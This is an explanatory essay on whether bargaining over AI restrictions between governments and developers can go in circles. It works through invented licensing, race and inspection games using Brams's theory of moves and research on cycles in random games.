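# Can bargaining over AI restrictions by threat and counter-move go on in a circle when nobody enforces the result?

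## What it means for bargaining over AI restrictions to cycle

Governments and AI developers disagree about how much to restrict the development and use of AI systems, and they settle much of this disagreement by bargaining. A government threatens stricter rules, a company threatens to take its business elsewhere, a second government retaliates against the first, and eventually one of them gives way. Usually no higher authority can hold the parties to what they agreed. The question is whether this bargaining must end, or whether threats, retaliation and concessions can lead the parties back to the arrangement they began with, where the process can start again.

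Bargaining between a shop and its supplier can follow this pattern. Suppose a supermarket pays a biscuit maker £1 a packet and announces that it will pay 90p from next month. The maker threatens to stop delivering. The supermarket cuts the price anyway, and the maker stops deliveries. After three weeks without the biscuits, the supermarket goes back to £1 and deliveries resume. Both firms have lost three weeks of sales, the price is what it was, and nothing in the settlement prevents the supermarket from trying the same cut again.

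Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treated strikes, boycotts and price wars as bargaining, because each side's success depends on what the other decides to do. A state that occupies or evacuates territory is also bargaining in his sense, even without formal talks. He also stressed that opponents share an interest in avoiding the most damaging outcomes, so a successful strike may even be one that never takes place.

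Some AI restrictions apply to hardware. Governments limit exports of advanced chips, or consider caps on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to produce a model. Other restrictions apply to finished models, and limit who may release them, to whom and for which uses. Developers also restrict themselves, by holding a model back or barring customers from certain uses. Schelling remarked that when nobody can observe whether a party is keeping its promise, the bargain may have to be tied to something visible, even if the parties care about something else. This helps explain why governments that care about what a model can do are interested in chips, which are easier to count.

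### States, moves and cycles

The terms used here to describe these exchanges come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A *state* is the combination of what each party is currently doing, for example "the supermarket pays £1 and the maker delivers". A party makes a *move* when it changes what it is doing, which turns one state into another. A threat is not yet a move, so the state did not change when the biscuit maker gave its warning, only when a party acted.

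Standard game theory assumes that the parties choose simultaneously, or at least without knowing each other's choice. The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves*, which introduces the political scientist Steven Brams's theory of that name, starts instead from the state the parties are already in, on the ground that most real conflicts have a history. On this view, signing a treaty is only the last in a series of moves, and the theory has to explain how the parties' separate calculations led them to an agreement.

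Each party ranks the states. With four states, its best gets a 4 and its worst a 1. These *ordinal payoffs* show only the order of a party's preferences, so its 4 may be far better than its 3 or barely better. We also can't add ranks up over time, so we can't use them to judge whether two good years make up for one bad month.

A *cycle* is a sequence of moves that returns to an earlier state and can repeat. The opposite is *convergence*, in which the bargaining reaches a state that no party leaves. Two other patterns can look like a cycle to the parties, because in both the bargaining continues without a settlement.

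In a deadlock the parties have stopped moving, so the bargaining has converged, but on a state that both would like to leave. Schelling described one way this can happen, in which the two sides commit themselves to incompatible positions. For example, a minister has promised voters strict rules, a company has promised investors that it will never accept them, and neither can give way without breaking its word. In an escalation the parties keep moving, but each move takes them to a new state, usually one that does them more harm. One side might answer a 10 per cent tariff with a 20 per cent tariff, and the other might respond with a ban. A cycle may do just as much harm, but it returns the parties to a state they have already been in.

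If two parties have two courses of action each, only four states are possible, so they cannot keep escalating to new ones. An exchange that never stops must eventually return to an earlier state, and if the parties then respond as they did the first time, the cycle repeats. Real disputes can escalate further, because tariffs can rise and bans can widen. Real parties also remember what happened, which the definition of a state leaves out. A supermarket that has seen its shelves empty may hesitate before the next price cut, even though the price and deliveries are the same as they were before the last one.

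Whether a cycle can arise depends on how the parties rank the states. *Theory of Moves* counts 78 structurally different games in which two parties have two choices each and rank the four resulting states without ties. It classes 36 of them as cyclic, meaning that moves can go around the four states in at least one direction without either party having to leave its own best state on its turn. This is a count of game types, so it doesn't measure how often actual disputes cycle. But the chapter cites the Arab-Israeli conflict as a reason to take cycles seriously, because the parties have returned to old positions many times.

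### Agreements without an enforcer

*Enforcement* means that an outside power can make parties keep an agreement or punish them for breaking it. For two firms in one country, that power is the courts. Schelling noted that being liable to lawsuits, though it looks like a burden, enables a company to borrow money or enter a contract, because it gives the other side a reason to trust the company's promise.

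States have no such court above them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, examined how states can cooperate without a supranational government, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Two states that agree to limit AI chips can write inspections and penalties into the text, but they have to apply those penalties themselves.

A developer's voluntary pledge lacks enforcement for a different reason. Courts exist, but a pledge to test models before release, or to pause under certain conditions, usually isn't a contract that anyone can sue over, and the company can rewrite it. When a government bargains with a company, the government can enforce its own law, though a company that has moved abroad is largely out of its reach. The company has less power to enforce the government's side of the bargain. If it stays in return for a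 promise of light rules, it may have little remedy if the next legislature tightens them.

The parties' own interests can hold an agreement in place instead. A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each party keeps, without outside enforcement, because it would be worse off breaking it. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, stated that a party stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value (the worth today) of its gains from continuing. If the supermarket could gain £5 million by cheating the biscuit maker once, but expects honest dealings to be worth £8 million today, it will stay honest even without a judge.

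*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes agreements in which the parties themselves decide whether a violation has occurred, nobody rules on whether it was deliberate or accidental, and the injured party can respond only by ending the agreement. Without a judge, an accident that one side takes for a breach can therefore start a new round of moves that neither side wanted.

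Lack of enforcement does not by itself produce a cycle. Fearon mentions air traffic control guidelines as an agreement that may need hardly any special arrangements to sustain it. For most other subjects, he distinguishes a bargaining problem from an enforcement problem. States first have to choose among several deals that are all better than none but that they rank differently. Then they have to keep one another from cheating on the deal they chose. States also reopen deals already in force when one of them threatens to return to non-cooperation unless the terms change. Such renegotiation is an obvious place for a cycle to begin, because the threat is to return to a situation the parties have already been in.

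### The licensing example

A small invented game illustrates these ideas. A government licenses the training and release of large AI models and can set light or strict rules. Under light rules, a developer notifies the authorities and goes ahead. Under strict rules, it needs approval before each release and must keep its training compute under a ceiling. The developer can stay in the country or leave, which means moving its training elsewhere and withdrawing its models from the local market. Each cell lists the government's rank first and the developer's second.

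| | Developer stays | Developer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Light rules** | (3, 4) | (2, 1) |
| **Strict rules** | (4, 2) | (1, 3) |

The government's best outcome (4) is strict rules with the developer staying, because it then has both the industry and control over it. Its second best (3) is light rules with the developer staying, because it has less control but keeps the jobs, the tax revenue and some view of what the company is doing. If the developer is abroad, the government prefers light rules (2) to strict ones (1), because strict rules would not apply to the company they were meant for, but would burden the firms that remained and give the developer a reason not to return.

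The developer's best state is to stay under light rules (4). Under strict rules it would rather leave (3) than stay (2), because the move is expensive but frees it from limits that still bind its competitors at home. Its worst state is to be abroad while the rules at home are light (1). It has then paid for the move and given up the home market, but has no advantage over the competitors that stayed, because strict rules no longer bind them.

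These ranks are illustrative and are not evidence about any actual government or company. Fearon doubted the value of such tables even for real cases. He thought that most of the effort goes into arguing about which preferences are right, and that no game with two choices per side represents bargaining well. The licensing example only shows what follows if two parties rank the states this way. A single change in ranking can alter the result. If the developer preferred strict rules to losing the market, its 2 and 3 would swap, and the bargaining would end after the government tightened the rules and the developer stayed.

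### Three standard games

Writers on arms control and AI races often discuss three other games, each with two parties who have two choices apiece. In all three, the parties are in the same position, so they could be two states or two rival developers. The row party's rank is listed first.

The *prisoner's dilemma* takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In the AI version, each party can either hold back from building a more powerful AI system or race ahead.

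| Prisoner's dilemma | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | (3, 3) | (1, 4) |
| **Race** | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |

A party that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Racing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is better whatever the other side does. Both parties race and end with their second-worst outcome, although joint restraint would have given both their second-best. Game theorists call the state (2, 2) a *Nash equilibrium* because neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. An agreement to hold back is hard to keep because each party does better by breaking it, at least in the short run. This is why Fearon used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to model the enforcement problem.

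*Chicken* is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

| Chicken | Other gives way | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | (3, 3) | (2, 4) |
| **Stand firm** | (4, 2) | (1, 1) |

In the mathematics magazine Plus, Brams modeled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken. The United States could blockade Cuba or bomb the missile sites, and the Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles or keep them there. If the United States bombed the sites and the Soviet Union kept its missiles there, the result would be nuclear war, the worst outcome for both. Chicken has two Nash equilibria, (4, 2) and (2, 4), and in each of them one party stands firm while the other gives way. Fearon counts Chicken as a minimal model of the bargaining problem because the parties agree that a collision would be terrible but disagree about who should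 swerve. The game also shows how a deadlock can become dangerous if both drivers have made themselves unable to swerve.

In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing. With the choices of the prisoner's dilemma the table looks like this:

| Stag hunt | Other holds back | Other races |
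|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | (4, 4) | (1, 3) |
| **Race** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each party's two highest ranks are swapped, so each prefers joint restraint to racing ahead alone. This makes joint restraint (4, 4) a Nash equilibrium. A party that is sure of the other's restraint has no reason to break the agreement, and needs no outside power to keep it there. Mutual racing (2, 2) is still an equilibrium too, since a party that expects the other to race will also race. The parties lack assurance about each other, but assurance would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would still be tempted to race.

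Each of these three games has at least one state from which neither party gains by moving alone. In each of the licensing example's four states, however, either the government or the developer would gain immediately by moving alone.

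## When one-step responses go round in a circle

Suppose the licensing example starts with light rules and a developer that stays. Each party makes *one-step responses*, meaning it takes any move that immediately improves its own position, without considering what the other will do next. The government tightens the rules, the developer leaves, the government loosens the rules again, and the developer returns.

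| Move | New state | Mover's rank before | Mover's rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tightens | Strict rules, developer stays | 3 | 4 |
| Developer leaves | Strict rules, developer abroad | 2 | 3 |
| Government loosens | Light rules, developer abroad | 1 | 2 |
| Developer returns | Light rules, developer stays | 1 | 4 |

The parties are back where they began, and the government has the same reason to tighten as before. Each move made the party that took it better off, but none of these gains lasted. The developer's departure, for example, took the government from its best state to its worst.

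We can draw the exchange as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each improving move. An arrow joins two states that differ only in what one party does, and points to the state that party prefers. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, survey what we can learn about games from such graphs. With two parties, two choices each and no ties, the graph is a square with one arrow along each side.

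Biggar and Shames show that these arrows can form only four patterns, apart from relabeling. In the prisoner's dilemma, both parties have a dominant strategy and every route ends at mutual racing. Chicken and the stag hunt share a second pattern, with two end points at opposite corners of the square. The licensing example has a third pattern if the developer prefers strict rules to losing the market, because then only the developer has a dominant strategy. In the original licensing example, the arrows run all the way round the square. Biggar and Shames call this fourth pattern Matching Pennies, after a game in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by showing the other side.

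### When improving moves must end

In a game with any finite number of states, improving moves must end, whatever order the parties make them in, if and only if the graph has no closed path, meaning a route along the arrows that leads back to its start. A game without such a path has the *finite improvement property*. The parties can follow a closed path forever, but without one they can never reach the same state twice, so they eventually run out of improving moves. They then stop at a state with no arrow leading out, which is a Nash equilibrium.

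Searching for closed paths is tedious when there are many states, and two parties with ten options each already have 100. Another way to check comes from Monderer and Shapley's 1996 work on potential games, which Biggar and Shames restate in terms of graphs. A *potential function* gives each state a number so that every improving move by any party raises the number. If such a function exists, the parties can't return to an earlier state through improving moves, because the number would have to fall.

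In the prisoner's dilemma, the number of parties racing works as a potential. The only improving move is to start racing, so every improving move adds 1, and the moves must stop at 2, when both parties are racing. For the stag hunt, we can give a state 1 if the parties are doing the same thing and 0 if they are not, and for Chicken we can swap these values. A rising potential doesn't mean that the parties are doing better, because in the prisoner's dilemma it is highest when both race, which is worse for both than if both held back.

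No potential exists for the licensing example. Its number would have to rise when the rules go from light to strict while the developer stays, and rise again at each further step round the square. The last step leads back to light rules with the developer staying, so the number for that outcome would have to be higher than itself.

Le Roux and Pauly (2016) state in *A Semi-Potential for Finite and Infinite Sequential Games (Extended Abstract)* that a game has a potential exactly when its improving moves contain no cycle, so the two tests always agree. If there is no cycle, we can find a potential by assigning each state the length of the longest route of arrows leading into it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this again gives 0, 1, 1 and 2.

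A closed path makes a cycle possible, but the parties can escape it if another arrow leads out. Suppose the government could also adopt strict rules with quick approvals. It prefers these to ordinary strict rules as long as the developer stays, and the developer would rather accept them than leave. The parties can still go round the old circle if the government tries ordinary strict rules first. But from every state, some series of improving moves leads to strict rules with quick approvals and the developer in the country, where both parties stop.

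*Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* calls games of this kind *weakly acyclic*. In any such game, a suitable scheduler, a rule that disallows certain moves, can guarantee that the parties reach an equilibrium. In the example, it would be enough to forbid the government from imposing ordinary strict rules while quick approvals were available.

Parties can also go round in circles over plans they never carry out. In a game with several stages, a strategy specifies what a party would do at every stage, including those that play never reaches, and many threats are plans for such unreached stages. Le Roux and Pauly studied the case where a party that changes course may revise only its decisions on the new course. In a finite game tree, the improving moves then always end at a Nash equilibrium, and the number of steps grows at most with the square of the game's size.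 This is encouraging for negotiations with a fixed last stage, but the licensing example has none, because either party can always reopen the matter.

### Brams's test for alternating moves

One-step responses exclude moves in which a party accepts a loss to force a reply, as workers do when they strike and give up wages in the hope of a better offer. The test for cycles in *Theory of Moves* allows such moves, because the parties take turns and a party refuses to move only when it already has its best outcome, a 4.

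The licensing example passes, since the party about to move holds 3, 2, 1 and 1 in turn. It passes in only one direction, which is enough. In the other direction, the developer would have to leave the country while the rules were light, which is its best state.

One-step responses go round in a circle in only 9 of the 36 games that pass, the ones with no state where both parties would stop. In the other 27, some party has to move at some point to an outcome that is worse for it. The chapter's main example, a game called Success, is one of the 27. In it, the row player has to leave its second-worst outcome for the state that is worst for both, because the column player will then move away, which gives the row player its second-best. A row player that made only one-step responses would stay at its second-worst outcome.

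To find out whether an AI race can cycle in Brams's sense, we have to apply the same test to the usual models of a race. The table shows how each party ranks the current outcome when its turn comes. The three standard games start with both parties holding back or giving way, and the licensing example starts with light rules and the developer in the country.

| Game | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Fourth turn |
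|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 2 | **4** |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 1 | **4** |
| Stag hunt | **4** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Licensing example | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, one party races, the other follows, and the first returns to restraint. The second party is now racing alone, which is its best outcome, and it won't give that up to complete the circle. In Chicken, the circle breaks when one driver has swerved and the other would have to swerve too. In the stag hunt, it breaks at the first move, because neither hunter wants to leave joint restraint. Reversing the direction only swaps the two parties, so the circle also fails that way in all three games.

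A game with two choices for each party cannot pass the test if both parties are in the same position. If they have the same best state, one of them would have to leave it to keep the circle going. Otherwise, their best states lie at opposite corners of the square. When the parties take turns, the same party moves at both of those corners, and it refuses to move from the one that is its own best state.

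Rivals in the same position in an AI race therefore can't cycle in this sense if they can only race or hold back. A regulator and a company can, because they want different things from the same rules. Rivals in the same position may also cycle if they have three choices, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to another.

### The inspection game

Inspections can produce a second cycle. Suppose a developer has promised to stay under a compute ceiling, and each month the government decides whether to inspect its data centers. If the developer breaches the ceiling, it gains 1 if the government doesn't inspect and loses 4 if it does. The government loses 1 whenever it inspects, but an inspection always finds a breach and prevents the damage. It loses 5 from an undetected breach. These invented numbers are amounts rather than ranks, so we can add and average them. The government's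 payoff comes first.

| | Developer complies | Developer breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **No inspection** | (0, 0) | (−5, 1) |
| **Inspection** | (−1, 0) | (−1, −4) |

If the government doesn't inspect, the developer gains 1 by breaching. The government then gains 4 by inspecting, because it loses 1 instead of 5. The developer gains 4 by complying again, and the government then gains 1 by ending the inspections. As in the licensing example, each step benefits the party that takes it, and the last one restores the developer's incentive to breach.

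Parties can avoid this cycle by making themselves unpredictable with a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If the government inspects with probability *p*, a developer that breaches gains 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 4 with probability *p*, for an average of 1 − 5*p*, which is zero when *p* is 20 percent. If the developer breaches with probability *q*, the government loses an average of 5*q* by not inspecting and always loses 1 by inspecting. These losses are equal when *q* is also 20 percent.

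At these rates neither party can do better by changing only its own behavior, so the mixture is a Nash equilibrium, although none of the four states is one. At any other rates, the cycle of responses starts again. If the government inspected only 10 percent of the time, for example, a breach would earn the developer 0.5 on average. The developer would then breach more often, which would give the government reason to inspect more.

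In this model, a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not breaches, because each party's rate depends on the other party's payoffs. If the penalty for a detected breach rose from 4 to 9, the government would need to inspect only 10 percent of the time, but the developer would still breach 20 percent of the time. If the cost of an inspection fell from 1 to 0.5, breaches would fall to 10 percent. These results depend on inspections always finding a breach, which may not hold for AI agreements.

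The parties can arrive at the same rates without choosing at random. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, analyze *fictitious play*, in which each party chooses the action that would have worked best against all of the other's past moves. Their formulas give how long the parties spend in each state of a four-state cycle. We can trace fictitious play through the inspection game month by month.

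Suppose the government has just stopped inspecting, and breaching would so far have earned the developer 16 less in total than complying. Without inspections, this gap shrinks by 1 a month, so the developer complies for 16 months and then starts to breach. The government has saved 16 by not inspecting during those months. Each month of undetected breach reduces that saving by 4, so after 4 months the government starts to inspect. Breaching is now 4 ahead on the developer's record, but one month of detected breach cancels this lead, and the developer complies again. The same month puts inspecting 4 ahead on the government's record, and it takes 4 months of inspecting a compliant developer to bring that lead back to zero. The government then stops inspecting, breaching is again 16 behind, and the cycle repeats.

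A full round takes 25 months. The developer breaches in 5 of those months (20 percent), and the government inspects in 5. The parties keep going round in a circle, but over many rounds their average conduct approaches the mixed equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that this holds for four-state cycles in general. If the parties responded only to each other's last move, each state would last one turn, so the developer would breach half the time and the government would inspect half the time.

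Mixing moves at random makes sense for inspections, which are frequent and work better as a surprise. It would fit the licensing example badly even if we had the amounts needed to calculate the mixture, because a government can't change its rules at random each month, and a developer can't keep moving abroad and back.

### Cycles in games with more options

Real rules have more than two settings. A compute ceiling can be set at many levels, exemptions can vary in breadth, and a company can move only some of its work. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, asked how common cycles are when payoffs are random. In their model, two players take turns, and each picks the best reply to the other's last move. When each player has only two options, any move that improves a player's payoff is also the best reply. The four possible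 outcomes then form a square, with an arrow on each side showing which way a player would move. Each arrow is equally likely to point either way, and 2 of the 16 possible arrangements go round in a circle, so 1 game in 8 has a cycle.

The share of games that contain a cycle rises quickly with the number of options. When each player has 30 options and the players' payoffs are unrelated, 84 percent of games contain at least one cycle. In 36 percent of games, no state exists at which both players would stop. Another 48 percent have both cycles and stopping points, so their outcome depends on where the players start and who moves first.

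Cycles are also more likely when the players' interests conflict. Pangallo and colleagues measured conflict by the correlation between the two players' payoffs, where −1 means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. At a correlation of −0.7, with only 10 options each, 2.7 percent of games have no cycles.

Best replies are a crude description of how people behave, so Pangallo and colleagues also simulated six learning rules, several of which are supported by experiments with human players. They drew 1,000 games with 20 options each and started every game from 100 different points. The relative size of a game's best-reply cycles accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often the learners failed to settle. This was true even of a rule under which the players tried to anticipate each other's next move. Most of the learners that failed to settle moved chaotically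 instead of following the cycles, so a cycle in the graph is better evidence that the parties won't settle than of which moves they will make.

*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) compares different kinds of large two-player games. The number of cycles, counting each equilibrium as a cycle of the shortest kind, grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. But the length of the longest cycle grows with the square root of the number of options, so large games tend to have few cycles, some of them long.

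The formulas they collect also show that the number of stopping points depends heavily on whether the players want the same things. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only about one in 9,200 random games with 10 options per player has a stopping point. If the players have identical payoffs, the average game has more than five, and these games never cycle because the shared payoff is a potential. Bargaining over AI restrictions lies between these extremes, since a government and a developer usually both lose if the industry leaves.

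In *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, Wiese and Heinrich (2021) found that the share of random games in which best replies settle goes to zero as the number of players or options increases.

These results depend on how players choose and the order in which they move. Karelas and colleagues cite a proof by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that players who accept any improvement will very probably reach a stopping point if there is one, whereas players who always choose their best reply will probably miss it. Other work they review found that large games rarely settle when players move in a fixed rotation, but that with many players a random order usually leads to a stopping point if one exists. In two-player games where each outcome has some chance, however small, of being worth the same to both players, best replies very probably settle once the game is large enough.

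We can't infer from this how often real bargaining goes in circles, because the payoffs of governments and companies aren't drawn at random. Pangallo and colleagues compare their method to that of the ecologist Robert May, who found that large random ecosystems were unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists had to ask how they differed from the random ones. If real bargaining rarely cycles, we can likewise ask why. The parties may have common interests, or they may look more than one step ahead.

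A shock may end a cycle or only interrupt it. Biggar and Papadimitriou call a cycle stable if parties that start slightly off it settle into the same long-run pattern. The cycle in the inspection game is not stable in this sense. If an accident doubled the developer's deficit from 16 to 32 at the start of a round, every later round would take 50 months instead of 25.

Longer cycles can be stable. The best-known example is Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game, in which two players have three options each. Under fictitious play, the players end up in a cycle of six states and stay longer in each one every time round, so even their average behavior never settles. Biggar and Papadimitriou give a practical test for whether a cycle is stable and prove that it always is if no improving move leads out of it. A single improving move out of the cycle, like the quick approvals in the licensing example, removes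 that guarantee.

Players don't always gain by leaving a cycle. In a three-player game that Biggar and Papadimitriou discuss, the players can do far better going round a stable six-state cycle than at the game's only equilibrium.

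## How looking ahead stops a cycle, and when it does not

In the licensing example, a government that foresaw the developer's departure might have left the rules unchanged. A *farsighted party* judges each move by where the whole exchange will end, and the theory of moves is a method for working out that outcome.

### The rules of the theory of moves

*Theory of Moves* gives six rules for two parties with two choices each.

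1. Play starts at an initial state, which is whatever the parties are already doing.
2. Either party can make the first move by changing its own conduct.
3. The other party can respond by changing its own conduct.
4. The parties keep taking turns until one of them declines to move. The state they have reached is the outcome.
5. If play returns to the initial state, it ends there.
6. Each party takes the other's reasoning into account. If one party wants to leave the initial state and the other wants to stay, the one that wants to leave gets its way.

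The sixth rule makes sense because neither party can stop the other from acting. A developer that is happy with light restrictions can't prevent the government from changing them. The fifth rule excludes endless cycling by assumption. Brams and Ismail (2021), in *Every Normal-Form Game Has a Pareto-Optimal Nonmyopic Equilibrium*, defend it by arguing that only the final state counts. Parties that receive nothing along the way gain nothing from a full circle, and making the moves may leave them worse off. Brams and Ismail therefore assume that nobody makes a first move that would only bring play back to the start.

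We find the outcome by *backward induction*. We start with the last possible move, work out what the party whose turn it is would do, and then go back one turn at a time. A *nonmyopic equilibrium* is a state that farsighted parties stay in, or move to from some starting state.

### The licensing example with farsighted parties

Suppose the rules are strict and the developer has already left. As in the old cycle, the government could then loosen the rules, the developer could return, the government could tighten the rules again, and the developer could leave again.

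At the fourth turn, the developer would be in the country under strict rules, a state it ranks 2. It would leave, because that returns play to the starting state, which it ranks 3. At the third turn, the developer would be in the country under light rules, a state the government ranks 3. The government would keep the rules light, because if it tightened them, the developer would leave and play would end in the government's worst state. At the second turn, the developer would be abroad under light rules, its worst state. It would return, because play would then stop at its best state. The government can therefore loosen the rules at the first turn and expect to end in a state it ranks 3 instead of one it ranks 1.

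The developer could also move first, by returning while the rules are strict. Each step in this direction would immediately make the party taking it worse off. The party with the last turn would refuse to move, so the party before it would gain nothing by moving, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. The developer therefore prefers to stay abroad. But the government wants to move, and under the sixth rule its preference prevails. Play ends with light rules and the developer in the country.

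No party wants to move against the old cycle's direction from the other three starting states either. The table shows what each party would do if play reached its turn in the usual direction.

| Starting state | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Fourth turn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules, developer stays | Government does nothing | Developer leaves | Government loosens | Developer returns | Light rules, developer stays |
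| Strict rules, developer stays | Developer does nothing | Government loosens | Developer returns | Government tightens | Strict rules, developer stays |
| Strict rules, developer abroad | Government loosens | Developer returns | Government stops | Developer leaves | Light rules, developer stays |
| Light rules, developer abroad | Developer returns | Government tightens | Developer stops | Government loosens | Strict rules, developer stays |

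In the first two rows, a first move would set off a full circle, so the party that could make it does nothing. In the last row, the developer comes home although it knows the government will then tighten the rules, because it prefers strict rules at home (2) to staying abroad while the rules at home are light (1). Leaving again wouldn't help, since the government would loosen the rules and the developer would be back where it started.

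The two states with the developer in the country are therefore the nonmyopic equilibria. Parties that go round in a circle when they look one step ahead can settle when they look further, and where they settle depends on the starting state. Brams and Ismail's results show that farsighted players settle in all nine of the two-by-two games in which one-step responses never do. In three of these games, they reach the same state wherever they start. The other six, including the licensing example, have two possible outcomes.

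Reaching a nonmyopic equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the parties will stay there. In the chapter's game Success, which also appeared in the discussion of cyclic games, players who start at (2, 4) move to (3, 3), and players who start at (3, 3) move to (2, 4). If they treated each outcome as a new starting state, they would go back and forth forever. The chapter suggests that we might think of these equilibria as states the players can reach. The licensing example doesn't have this problem, because players who start at either of its equilibria stay there.

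The government prefers to end with strict rules and the developer with light ones, so each has a reason to influence where play starts. *Theory of Moves* analyzes such contests with an *anticipation game*, in which each cell shows the players' ranks for the outcome reached from that starting state.

| | Developer stays | Developer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Light rules** | (3, 4) | (4, 2) |
| **Strict rules** | (4, 2) | (3, 4) |

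The government wants play to start under strict rules if the developer is in the country and under light rules if the developer is abroad. The developer wants the opposite in each case. If they respond to this table one step at a time, they repeat the same cycle as before. Looking ahead settles the exchange once the parties have a starting state, but they can still go in a circle over what that state should be.

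### Farsighted rivals in a race

The starting state also matters when two rivals can each race or hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, farsighted rivals that are both holding back continue to do so, because if one raced the other would follow, and both would end with a payoff of 2 instead of 3. If both are already racing, they keep racing, because the first to hold back would fall behind and its rival would have no reason to give up its best outcome.

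The prediction is less secure when only one party is racing. Under the six rules alone, the party that is behind would start racing too, and both would end with a 2. Brams and Ismail change this result by adding a convention that the leader gives up its lead first, because it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, while the other party waits. For this to work between AI developers, the leader would have to be confident that its rival was about to catch up, and the rival would have to trust the leader to slow down.

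Farsighted rivals in a stag hunt can escape mutual racing without this convention. One holds back and accepts its worst outcome for a turn, because its rival then does best by holding back too. A party that looked only one step ahead would never make this first move.

### How much depends on when play stops

In both the third and fourth rows of the table of turns, the government reaches a state where the rules are light and the developer is in the country. It stops there in the third row but tightens the rules in the fourth. Its preferences and the developer's next option are the same in both rows. The only difference is how many moves remain before the circle closes. In a dispute that has lasted for years, the parties may not agree on where the circle began or, therefore, on how many moves remain.

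In *Long-Term Behavior in the Theory of Moves* (1998), the mathematician Stephen Willson removed the rule that play ends when it returns to the start. He let each party pass instead of moving, and ended play only when both pass in succession or when they have made a total of *n* moves. In *Ultimate Outcomes in Refugee Negotiations* (2007), Ericson and Zeager argue that ending play after two successive passes describes negotiations better, since both sides then have to accept the result. A pass also gives the turn to the other party, so play can change direction.

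Willson proved that the outcomes eventually become periodic in *n*. Once the limit is high enough, raising it by a fixed number, the period, leaves every outcome unchanged. When we apply his rules to the licensing example, the period is 2, and it makes no difference which party has the first turn.

| Starting state | Outcome if *n* is even | Outcome if *n* is odd (3 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules, developer stays | Light rules, developer stays | Strict rules, developer stays |
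| Strict rules, developer stays | Strict rules, developer stays | Light rules, developer stays |
| Strict rules, developer abroad | Light rules, developer stays | Strict rules, developer stays |
| Light rules, developer abroad | Strict rules, developer stays | Light rules, developer stays |

The even column matches the results under Brams's rules, which allow at most four moves in a game of this size. With an odd limit, each starting state leads to the opposite outcome.

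We can see why by starting with the developer in the country under light rules and raising the limit one move at a time, which reverses the result each time. If only one move is possible, the government tightens the rules because the developer can't respond. With two, the developer would respond by leaving, so the government does nothing. With three, the government could loosen the rules after the developer left, putting the developer in its worst state, so the developer would stay under strict rules and the government tightens them. With four, the developer could come back at the end, so it would be willing to leave, and the government gains nothing by tightening.

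Ericson and Zeager describe the same alternation in a game that models a refugee negotiation. Assuming a last move makes sense when a treaty conference has a closing date or a legislature is about to dissolve. Otherwise, it's hard to see why a government should get its preferred rules if *n* is 101 and the developer its own if *n* is 102.

In *Classifying Limited-Move Stability Cycles in 2 × 2 Games*, Rêgo, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) studied a related model for all 78 two-by-two games. The parties foresee a fixed number of moves, called the horizon, and play ends as soon as one of them declines to move, as in Brams's rules. As the horizon grows, the predictions repeat with a period of 1, 2 or 4. Every game with a period of 2 lacks a state where parties who foresee only one move would stop. By their formula, the licensing example also has a period of 2 in this model. An earlier classification,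 Frank Zagare's *Limited move equilibria in 2 × 2 games*, found only 29 of the 78 games, or 37 percent, in which a single outcome is stable however many moves the players can make.

This model assumes that the horizon shrinks with each move, so a party that starts with three moves ahead of it has two after the first. Real parties may instead look equally far ahead at every decision. Suppose the government and the developer always look three moves ahead. When the rules are light, the government tightens them because it expects the developer to stay. The developer then looks three moves ahead from the new state and leaves, because it expects the government to loosen the rules and keep them light. The government does loosen them and the developer returns, but the government then looks three moves ahead again and tightens the rules.

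These parties repeat the same cycle as parties that look one move ahead, and this happens whenever parties look an odd number of moves ahead. Parties settle if they always look two or four moves ahead. Looking ahead can therefore fail to stop a cycle if each party assumes that the exchange will end sooner than it does.

Ericson and Zeager compared Brams's and Willson's rules with the history of eight refugee crises. In one, Thailand refused asylum to new refugees from Indochina in 1978 and 1979, when the United States had not yet accepted any of the refugees already in Thailand for resettlement. In another, Cuba let people emigrate in 1965. For the Cuban case, Brams's rules predict that play ends in the state where it began, while Willson's predict that it ends in a different one.

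Ericson and Zeager conclude that Willson's rules explain some of the eight outcomes better and none decidedly worse. This is weak evidence for either set of rules, because they inferred the parties' rankings from accounts written after the events and had too few cases for a statistical test. The comparison does show that the choice of stopping rule can change what the theory predicts about a real dispute.

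### Payoffs along the way

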